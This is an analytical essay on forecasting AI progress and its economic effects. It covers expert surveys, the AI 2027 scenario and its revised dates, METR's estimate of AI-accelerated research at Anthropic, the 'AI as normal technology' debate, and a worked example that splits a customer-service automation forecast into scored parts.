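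The 69-year gap is weak evidence about how long adoption takes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the gap to the later date requiring economic deployment as well as capability, but Grace and colleagues told respondents in both questions to think about feasibility, not adoption. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation, and the two dates should be nearly the same. Respondents may have thought about adoption anyway, or they may have found a machine surgeon harder to imagine than a machine that can do each thing a surgeon does.

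The forecast dates also change quickly. A similar survey one year earlier gave 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. The newer answers date from 2023, so they don't reflect what AI researchers have learned since.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a more frequent survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers capabilities, adoption and effects separately. In April and May 2026 the institute asked panellists about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a system on sale that outperforms 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. Because the system must be on sale and within the price limit, the forecast is about when an application becomes available, but the definition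 doesn't require anyone to buy it.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050. If 2050 is the midpoint, the overall chance by that year is half of 80 per cent, or about 40 per cent, and it doesn't reach 50 per cent until about 2057.

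The same experts give a 70 per cent chance that AI will matter at least as much as electricity by 2040. But their answers imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. Many of them therefore expect very large effects from systems that fall short of AGI.

Karger and colleagues surveyed about 560 people, including economists and employees of AI companies, between October 2025 and February 2026. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* reports that 61 per cent of the economists expected moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030, yet the experts' median forecast of economic growth was an ordinary 2.5 per cent a year. Karger and colleagues also asked what would follow from each speed of progress, so forecasts of AI's capability can be separated from forecasts of its effects.

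InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* reports economists' forecasts of the share of American adults who have or want a job. The share was 62.6 per cent in 2025. The economists expected it to be 59.2 per cent in 2050 if AI progressed slowly and 55.0 per cent, about four points lower, if it progressed rapidly. They were much less sure about the rapid case, with a range from 45.5 to 61.0 per cent.

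### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known early dates come from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario published that April. In it, an AI company automates its programming, then its research, and by the end of 2027 has superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. Kokotajlo and his co-authors called 2027 the most likely year, but their medians were later. For example, someone might give 2027 a 20 per cent chance, earlier years 10 per cent, and spread the other 70 per cent thinly over the decades after it. The most likely year would then be 2027, but the median would be later.

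The group, now called the AI Futures Project, has revised its dates several times.

| When | What the date refers to | Date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence, in the scenario | End of 2027 |
| Around the turn of 2026 | AI that can program on its own | Early 2030s |
| Around the turn of 2026 | Superintelligence | 2034 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder, Kokotajlo's median | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 |
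| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo's forecast | Even chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, all the forecasters | Probably during 2027 |

The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* gives the forecasts for early 2026, and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the April figures. An automated coder exists once a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman AI researcher exists once a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Neither definition requires any change in the economy outside that company.

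*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) also puts the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent, depending on the forecaster. An 11-week study by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, changed the forecasters' minds most. It examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues convert this into a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone (2^0.8, which is 80 per cent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale).

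Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent. They responded partly by keeping only the simulations that matched METR's figure, which gave a median date of February 2027 for the superhuman researcher. This is risky, because such an unlikely observation may mean that the model is wrong, and the simulations that match it come from the same model. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

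METR's estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the tests. It falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, which by the same arithmetic would leave a speed-up from AI of only about 1.3. Most of the tests also involved tasks with clear answers. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the evidence.

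The new dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says the group now forecasts progress "as fast as is technically feasible". The IEA's energy scenarios similarly hold only for a stated set of policies. The assumption matters because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for companies to coordinate on a slower pace.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that the dates should be earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent. He also distinguishes between when a system gains a capability, when it affects the physical world, and when people can no longer change the outcome. Someone worried about losing control of AI may need only the first and last of these dates, so slow adoption in hospitals and factories offers them little reassurance.

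### The record of capability forecasts

In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on AI tests. His *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) compares their forecasts with the results. The table adds later forecasts that have since been checked.

| Forecast | Expected | What happened | Progress compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics problems, made in 2021 for June 2022 | 12.7% correct | 50.3% | Much faster |
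| Exam questions in 57 subjects, made in 2021 for June 2022 | 57.1% correct | 67.5% | Faster |
| Pictures altered to fool the software, made in 2021 for June 2022 | 70.4% correct | 66.6% | Slower |
| Gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, made in 2022 by superforecasters | 2035 | 2025 | Ten years sooner |
| The same, made in 2022 by AI experts | 2030 | 2025 | Five years sooner |
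| Measurable AI progress, *AI 2027*, made in 2025 | The scenario's pace | 65% of that pace in 2025, 70 to 90% by August 2026 | Slower |
| Software tasks done with 80% success, made by experts in spring 2026 for the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours long | 3.1 hours by 8 May | Probably faster |

Superforecasters are people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting contests. In 2022 they put the chance of an AI winning Olympiad gold by 2025 at 2.3 per cent, while AI experts put it at 8.6 per cent.

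The last row refers to METR's measure of task length, the time a human expert would need for a piece of software work. When the spring survey opened, the longest tasks an AI could finish 80% of the time took an expert an hour and a half. Before the survey closed, an Anthropic model had achieved more than four-fifths of the increase in task length expected by December.

Most of these forecasts of AI capability were too slow, unlike the famous forecasts about cars, offices and shopping. One exception was about altered pictures, which test how an AI copes with an opponent. Progress on reliability has often lagged behind progress on average performance, as it did with driverless cars. Another exception, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than almost anyone else did, so it could be too fast while more cautious forecasts were too slow. These few forecasts were chosen because someone had scored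 them, so they are weaker evidence than a check of a whole list.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave the 65 per cent figure, which they later raised to about 75. At 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, a year of its predicted progress takes about eighteen months. But the average combines very different measures. According to a discussion at Second Thoughts, their estimate of how much AI sped up AI research was then only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted, while the leading companies' revenue was at 80 per cent and has since moved ahead of the scenario. By November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the research speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Part of that reversal must be real acceleration, but some of it probably comes from replacing one rough estimate with another that used a different method.

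Even a good measure of capability doesn't transfer easily from one kind of work to another. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster reports that he had expected AI to manage tasks about four times as long as those it manages on METR's test when a computer could easily check the result, but found that it managed tasks about 20 times as long. On tasks picked at random from the work of AI companies, it managed tasks only a half or a third as long as on METR's test. A model that can do a ten-hour task on METR's test might therefore do a 200-hour task that is easy to check but only a three- to five-hour piece of ordinary work.

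Forecasts about AI's effects on society have done worse than forecasts about its capabilities. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) calls the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 looks like*, "eerily accurate". The scenario's predictions about social effects mostly got the direction wrong, as Kokotajlo has conceded. The *AI 2027* team counts public attention to AI as its biggest miss so far. *AI 2027* also predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which did not happen. Wise found the same pattern in much older American predictions.

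### The argument that effects will take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* two weeks after *AI 2027*. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, and to take a similarly long time to have that effect. In slides for the World Bank, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

In their account, each stage from capability to diffusion has its own speed limit. A better model mainly speeds up the earliest stages, while the last depends on organisations and laws adapting to the technology. That last stage can be slow. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

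A better model also tends to speed up parts of a job that weren't holding it back. Earlier software has already produced most of the easy gains in office work, and the remaining gains often depend on what a regulator or competitor does. If both sides in a lawsuit can write briefs twice as fast, the court may receive twice as many briefs.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people mistake deployment for diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of users overnight, but nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 per cent of its users chose one on any given day. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, then took roughly another year to reach 200 million. In 2024, about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all work hours. If it cut the time for that work by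 a quarter, output per hour would rise by less than 1 per cent.

Doctors are a similar case. A majority told the American Medical Association that they used AI, but much of that use was transcribing dictated notes, and the share who asked it for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11 to 12 per cent in a year. Prospect reports that hospital software for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, has often failed in real use after promising trials.

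This view is about what happens after a model exists, so how good the model is doesn't count as evidence for or against it. But Narayanan and Kapoor also made predictions about capability, including that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. In June 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI had out-argued debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This is evidence against the persuasion prediction but doesn't settle it, because giving to charity isn't clearly against the giver's interest.

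### Replies

One objection is that AI doesn't have to wait for the things earlier technologies needed, because people can use it on the phones and computers they already own. This removes most of the cost of trying it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this probably made diffusion slightly faster but made it feel much faster, because people now have to decide whether to use each new feature as soon as it appears. They think the slow steps come later, when firms have to change how they work.

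Others reject the comparison with past technologies. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but denies that this shows AI is continuous with earlier inventions. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* points out that when machines replaced muscles, people moved to work that used their brains, and it is unclear where they would move if machines did that work too. Even if that change took decades, it would hardly be normal. This objection concerns the name and the likely size of the change more than the timing.

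The objection about AI research does more to weaken the case for a long delay. When a laboratory uses its own AI to build better AI, the inventor and the customer are the same company. It has no old factory to write off, it needs no licence, and the system is useful even if nobody else owns one. Programmers can often check the work by running it, so a mistake wastes an hour rather than killing someone. Most of the causes that delayed electric motors and driverless cars are weak or missing here, much as they were for solar panels. The average lag of about four decades between a technology's invention and its adoption by a country measures something different from a laboratory's use of its own AI.

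Anthropic estimates that its model Claude "led" under 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It is for one of three measures proposed in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The other two are how well staff oversee the AI's actions and how the company divides its computing power.

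*OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimates of how often its AI agents finished research tasks without human help.

| Type of task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Monitoring a training run | Not given | 79% |
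| Writing the code that runs models for customers | Not given | 25% |

These percentages don't translate directly into faster progress. If AI did a share *s* of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, one step after another, the whole job would go

1 ÷ (1 − s)

times as fast. A share of 26 per cent gives 1.35 times, 46 per cent gives 1.85 times, and a tenfold speed-up needs 90 per cent. OpenAI's figure is also a success rate on tasks that researchers chose to hand over, so the share of all their work is probably lower. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, the company wrote that research has many possible bottlenecks and that overall progress would probably lag behind such measures. Its people still chose the priorities and judged the results.

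However, the formula ignores that agents can run many experiments at once, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its report, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if each speed-up helps to produce the next one, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Her conclusion depends on this compounding, which METR's single estimate of the current pace cannot establish.

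### What a fast laboratory does for a slow economy

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI that improves itself would still meet obstacles outside the laboratory, such as regulation, that better design can't remove. We can estimate how much these obstacles matter with the earlier example of an effect that needs three things, each with a median delay of three years. Suppose one of the three is a better model, and it arrives immediately.

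| Median wait | All three still needed | Better model already here |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions develop side by side | 6.8 years | 5.3 years |
| Conditions must follow one another | 11.6 years | 7.3 years |

A sudden advance in AI shortens a much longer wait by one and a half to four years if the other two delays stay the same. The main dispute is whether they would. People who expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027 usually say the other delays would shrink too, because such AI could redesign a firm's software, run its training and find the rare failures that hold back robots. That is plausible for technical delays, but much less so for a rule that only a doctor may sign a scan, unless governments change the rule or companies run by AI start competing with the old ones.

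Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learns to improve itself. Since they wrote that, METR has found that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. Their claim about most of the economy may still hold, but their claim that researchers were nowhere close to AI that improves itself looks much weaker than it did in 2025.

### Use and effects in late 2026

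About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Among computing and publishing firms the share is above 60 per cent. AI use is more common among workers than among businesses. In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), 53 per cent of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it every day. A forecast that "half of workers will use AI by 2026" is therefore right if "use" means a few times a year and badly wrong if it means every day.

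AI has had little effect on profits. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, no more than before. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". He estimates that building data centres has raised American output by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the effects of the accompanying rise in share prices. This increase comes from spending on AI and would have happened even if nobody found AI useful.

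The history of computers would suggest small gains at this stage. National productivity growth picked up only in about 1995, long after computers had become common in offices. But gains would also be small if AI were never going to raise productivity much, and the J-curve can be used to explain them away for years, so small gains alone aren't enough to tell which is the case.

The effects on jobs are also small so far. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The count is rough, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or not mention it when it was the cause. Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction has added 319,000 jobs above the earlier trend. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026,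 although hiring had stalled and the number of jobs fell by 6,000 that month.

The clearest warning sign is that employment has fallen in the United States among young people starting out in occupations where AI can do much of the work. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted AI, so something else may have caused part of it. Davis (2026) found that employment in the sectors most exposed to AI has grown more slowly than in the rest of the American economy since late 2022. Wages in those sectors have not fallen, although they should have if machines were already doing the same work for less than people can afford to accept.

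## Writing an AI forecast in separate parts

Two forecasters can publish the same probability for different reasons, so a forecaster should estimate each part of a forecast separately and publish every number. The example here is the forecast that companies will handle half of US customer-service contacts without a person by the end of 2032, and all its probabilities are illustrative.

Companies have already published similar forecasts. The research firm Gartner (2025) predicted that AI would resolve 80 per cent of common customer-service issues on its own by 2029. Salesforce, which sells customer-service software, published *AI Expected to Resolve Half of Service Cases by 2027, Data Shows* (2025), which reports what people who work in customer service expect. Neither headline separates what AI will be able to do from how many companies will let it do so.

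### The mechanism and the event

The mechanism claim, which has no date, is that companies will let AI handle most customer requests if it can resolve them about as reliably as staff for much less money. *Voice AI in the Contact Centre* puts the average cost of a call to an employee at $7.16, compared with about $0.40 for a call handled by voice AI. The main reason for doubt is that customers may dislike dealing with AI so much that companies keep using staff. The forecaster gives the mechanism a probability of 0.8.

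The event needs a resolution criterion, because current figures depend heavily on who reports them. In *Salesforce Says AI Will Handle 50% of Customer Service Cases by 2027* (Martin, 2025), 6,500 service professionals estimated that AI handled 30 per cent of cases in 2025. But when Gartner (2024) surveyed 5,728 customers in December 2023, self-service had fully resolved only 14 per cent of their issues, and only 36 per cent of those they called very simple. AI improved between the two surveys, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because a company can count a case as handled when the customer has given up.

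The meaning of "contact" could change too. Gartner's *Customer Service Leaders Should Strategically Integrate Agentic AI to Enhance Efficiency* (2025) predicts that by 2030 machines acting for customers will start half of all service requests. Suppose AI handles 30 of 100 contacts from people. If customers' software then sends another 100 and AI handles them all, AI's share rises to 65 per cent, although it still handles only 30 of the 100 contacts from people.

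The example therefore counts only contacts that a person starts. A contact counts as handled without a person if no employee takes part and the customer doesn't come back about the same problem within a week. The forecaster also names in advance the survey that will measure this.

### The capability and its test

Researchers already test AI on customer service. In τ-bench, a simulated customer asks to change a flight or an order, and the AI has to use the company's software and follow its rules. *J-tau* (2026) reports that some of the tasks are impossible and that the scoring overrates some models, so a forecaster should check a test before relying on it.

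*τ-Voice* (2026) extended these tasks to speech. GPT-5 solved 85 per cent of them in writing, but voice systems solved 31 to 51 per cent in clean conditions and 26 to 38 per cent in realistic ones. Newer models may do much better. Still, a test has to include phone calls, because 62 per cent of customer contacts come by voice, according to *Voice AI in the Contact Centre*. If AI handled every written contact and no calls, it would cover only 38 per cent of contacts. To reach half, it would also have to handle about a fifth of the calls.

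A company with thousands of customers needs an AI system that succeeds consistently. *DuplexWorld* (2026) uses a measure called Pass^k, the chance that an AI succeeds on all of *k* attempts at the same task. In the example, AI has the capability once a system on sale solves 80 per cent of a fixed set of spoken and written requests in all four attempts at each. If failures were random, the system would need a success rate of about 95 per cent on each attempt.

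The forecaster gives a 0.5 chance that a system passes in 2027, 0.3 that one passes in 2030, and 0.2 that none does until after 2032. These three dates stand in for a full range.

### The conditions between capability and effect

After a system passes the test, companies and customers still have to use it. The table gives the chance of meeting each condition within two and five years of the system passing the test, assuming the conditions above it have been met.

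| Condition | Within 2 years | Within 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Companies connect the AI to their order, billing and account systems | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| Enough customers let the AI finish instead of asking for a person | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| No law sends most calls to a person | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| All three | 0.1 | About 0.4 |

Knight (2026) reports in *Customer service AI adoption outpaces orchestration* that many companies use AI in customer service, but few have connected their systems so that the AI can fully resolve a request. Offices had the same problem in the 1970s, when they installed machines before changing the work around them.

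Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March. Half said AI made their dealings with companies easier, but 87 per cent said it was essential to be able to reach a person. That need not prevent companies from automating most calls, since they can offer a person on every call and most callers may not need one.

The legal condition is uncertain mainly because Congress has shown some interest. The *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) went to a Senate committee in July 2025. *Gallego, Justice Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, from the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, says the bill would ensure that callers can speak to a person in the United States.

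### Combining the parts

If a system passes the test in 2027, companies have five years to reach half of contacts by 2032. If one passes in 2030, they have two. So the chance is

0.8 × (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.184

or about 18 per cent. Changing one part at a time shows how much each matters.

| Change to the forecast | Chance of half by 2032 |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| The mechanism is certainly real | 23% |
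| AI certainly passes the test in 2027 | 32% |
| Adoption is faster: 0.5 within two years, 0.8 within five | 44% |
| Companies certainly meet every condition within two years | 64% |

People who argue about AI "timelines" usually mean the date when AI will be able to do something. In this example, being certain of the earliest date adds only 14 percentage points to the chance of the event. Someone who is sure of capable AI in 2027 but expects slow adoption gives the event a 32 per cent chance, while someone who is unsure of the capability but expects faster adoption gives it 44 per cent. If a system were certain to pass, but only in 2030, the chance would fall to 8 per cent.

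There is some evidence that experts disagree mainly about AI's adoption and effects. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists about three possible levels of AI in 2030, then broke down the spread in their growth forecasts by source. Disagreement about the effects of a given level of AI accounted for 16 per cent of the spread, and disagreement about which level AI would reach for 0.3 per cent. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

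The economist Tom Cunningham had concluded the opposite, that people disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Each conclusion may be true of different people. The economists expected growth of 3.3 per cent a year with the most capable AI and 2.0 per cent with the least, so how capable AI becomes could not change their forecasts much. If someone thinks the most capable AI would multiply growth tenfold, their forecast depends heavily on when it arrives.

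### Models that already separate capability from adoption

Karger and colleagues also asked economists what share of work hours AI would assist. The share was about 3 per cent in 2024. The economists expected it to reach 24 per cent in 2030 and 62 per cent in 2050 if AI surpassed people at most mental and physical tasks, including customer service, by 2030.

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) multiply the share of the economy's tasks that AI can affect by the share of that work people actually do with AI.

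| | Tasks AI can affect | Share of those done with AI | Share of all tasks done with AI | GDP compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 14% | 10% | 1.4% | Not given |
| 2030, modest change | 20% | 20% | 4% | 1.6% higher |
| 2030, substantial change | 30% | 40% | 12% | 8.3% higher |
| 2030, extreme change | 50% | 60% | 30% | 32% higher |

The three scenarios have no probabilities attached. In all three, the share of affected work done with AI grows by a larger factor than the share of tasks AI can affect. Even in the extreme scenario, AI use rises sixfold while the share of tasks AI can affect rises 3.6-fold.

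The separation isn't complete, because the starting figure of 14 per cent comes from the tasks for which people already use Anthropic's Claude at work, so it partly measures adoption. This doesn't change the results for GDP, which depend only on the product of the two shares, but it matters to a forecaster who wants to know which share to revise.

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) uses the same multiplication and stresses the speed of adoption, which largely determines whether institutions have time to absorb displaced workers. Both papers assume adoption follows an S-curve. *GATE* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, links a model of AI development, driven by computing power, to a model of automation and a model of economic growth that includes adjustment costs. Users can change the assumptions and rerun it. These models cover the whole economy, so they can't replace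 a list of obstacles in one industry. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls for such models and for more economists in a field that computer scientists dominate.

### What new evidence should change

The forecaster should say beforehand which part each kind of news would alter.

| Observation | Part to revise |
|---|---|
| A system passes the test, or scores on phone calls stop rising | Date of the capability |
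| Many more companies connect AI to their billing systems | Speed of adoption |
| Congress gives callers a right to a person | Speed of adoption |
| Companies that have met every condition still use staff for most contacts | Mechanism |
| Companies lay off service staff | None, because the forecast isn't about jobs |

*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) describes a mistake in its own earlier method, which used the share of firms adopting AI to update an estimate of what AI could do. In health care, AI could become far more capable while adoption hardly moved because hospitals were waiting for the regulator to clear products, and the method would have recorded no progress.

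The same mistake is easy to make with customer service. Gartner (2026) found that only 24 per cent of service leaders could show positive financial returns from AI, although they had put a median of 12 per cent of their 2025 budgets into it. Gartner's analyst attributed this more to a mismatch with customer expectations than to the limits of the technology. If the analyst is right, the finding should lower the forecaster's estimate of adoption speed but not change the forecast date of the capability.

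The effect on jobs needs a separate forecast, as it did for bank tellers and radiologists. In a Gartner (2026) survey of 321 service leaders, 31 per cent had made or planned layoffs because of AI, while 85 per cent were giving their staff wider duties.

### Scoring the parts when the date passes

Suppose that a system passes the test in 2027 but AI handles only 35 per cent of contacts in 2032. Two forecasters had both published 18 per cent. One made the forecast above and mainly doubted adoption. The other mainly doubted the technology, giving it a 23 per cent chance of passing in 2027 and no chance from 2028 to 2032. That forecaster was certain that adoption would take at most five years if the mechanism was real.

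The Brier score, a common way to score a probability, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better.

| Question | Doubted adoption | Doubted the technology | Outcome | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of contacts by 2032? | 18% | 18% | No | 0.03 and 0.03 |
| Test passed in 2027? | 50% | 23% | Yes | 0.25 and 0.59 |
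| If so, half of contacts within five years? | 32% | 80% | No | 0.10 and 0.64 |

The overall scores are identical, but the person who doubted adoption understood the situation much better, which nobody could have learned from the 18 per cent.

The mechanism is harder to score, because slow adoption and a false mechanism look the same in 2032. The forecaster can still revise the belief that the mechanism is real, using the arithmetic for an overdue event. That belief started at 80 per cent, and a real mechanism had a 0.6 chance of taking longer than five years, so the belief falls to 0.48 ÷ (0.48 + 0.2), or 71 per cent. If the first system had passed only in 2030, the belief would fall to 78 per cent. If none had passed by 2032, it would stay at 80, because nothing would have tested the mechanism.

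### Research inside a laboratory

A forecast that AI will do half of a laboratory's research work by 2032 needs a different list of conditions, because the laboratory both develops and uses the AI. The laboratory needs enough computing power to run the experiments its AI proposes, and a way to check results when the right answer isn't obvious. Managers have to give the AI access to the systems it needs. The forecast also assumes that neither the company nor a government decides to slow the work down.

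Suppose the mechanism and the capability dates are the same as before, but the laboratory has a 0.9 chance of meeting its conditions within two years and a 0.95 chance within five.

| | Customer service | Laboratory research |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for 2032 | 18% | 60% |
| Capability certain in 2027 | 32% | 76% |
| All conditions certain within two years | 64% | 64% |

For the laboratory, certainty about the capability adds 16 points and certainty about adoption adds only four. Arguing about timelines is therefore useful there, but we would learn little about call centres from it.

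The list changes again if the forecast is about discoveries across the economy. Korinek and colleagues assume that physical tasks, such as laboratory experiments, still limit research when AI does the thinking. AI-assisted research then raises output per worker by well under 1 per cent by 2030, even in their extreme scenario. They call this a likely lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

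### Objections to splitting a forecast

The parts depend on each other. Whatever brings capable AI early, such as a surge of investment, may also help companies connect their systems. If so, adoption should be faster when AI passes the test in 2027. Raising the five-year chance of adoption from 0.4 to 0.6 in that case alone lifts the forecast from 18 to 26 per cent. Forecasters can account for this by estimating each part on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, with a separate adoption figure for each capability date.

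Errors in the separate parts can also share a cause. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, point out that multiplying two estimates that are each 20 per cent too high gives a result 44 per cent too high. A gloomy forecaster who sets three parts each 20 per cent too low ends up with about half the right answer. It helps to get the capability dates and the adoption speeds from different people.

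Splitting a forecast into a long list of conditions tends to push the estimate down. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* gives the example of the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50 per cent chance at each stage, which implied about a 2 per cent chance of winning the nomination. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put it at 75 per cent. Trump won the nomination.

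*Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks Silver's main mistake was failing to imagine how a candidate who had already passed four stages would look. People are also reluctant to give any single step a chance of 95 or 99 per cent, so every extra step lowers the combined estimate. Ten conditions at 90 per cent each give a combined chance of only 35 per cent. A forecaster should keep the list to three or four conditions, merge those that companies would probably meet together, and leave out any that the effect doesn't need.

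The forecast should also include other routes to the same event. Ordinary websites and apps with no AI might resolve enough requests to reach half, and a 5 per cent chance of that would raise the forecast from 18 to 22 per cent. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the opposite bias, in which a long list of routes can make almost anything look likely. Three independent routes with a 20 per cent chance each give a 49 per cent chance that at least one succeeds.

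It is also unclear whether splitting makes forecasts more accurate. MacGregor and Armstrong asked 280 people to estimate ten quantities, either directly or by splitting them into parts. Splitting helped with five of the six large, unfamiliar numbers. Direct guesses at the annual number of US car accidents were typically off by a factor of 93, while estimates built from parts were typically off by a factor of 1.9. But splitting made estimates worse for three of the four small numbers. These people were estimating existing facts, and *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* found hardly any tests of multiplying probabilities to forecast events.

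The better reason to split a forecast is that people can see afterwards which part failed. To guard against losing accuracy, a forecaster can also write down a direct estimate before multiplying the parts. Someone whose direct estimate for customer service was 45 per cent would have to explain why the parts multiplied to 18 per cent, and the table of changes suggests that they probably expect faster adoption than they listed.
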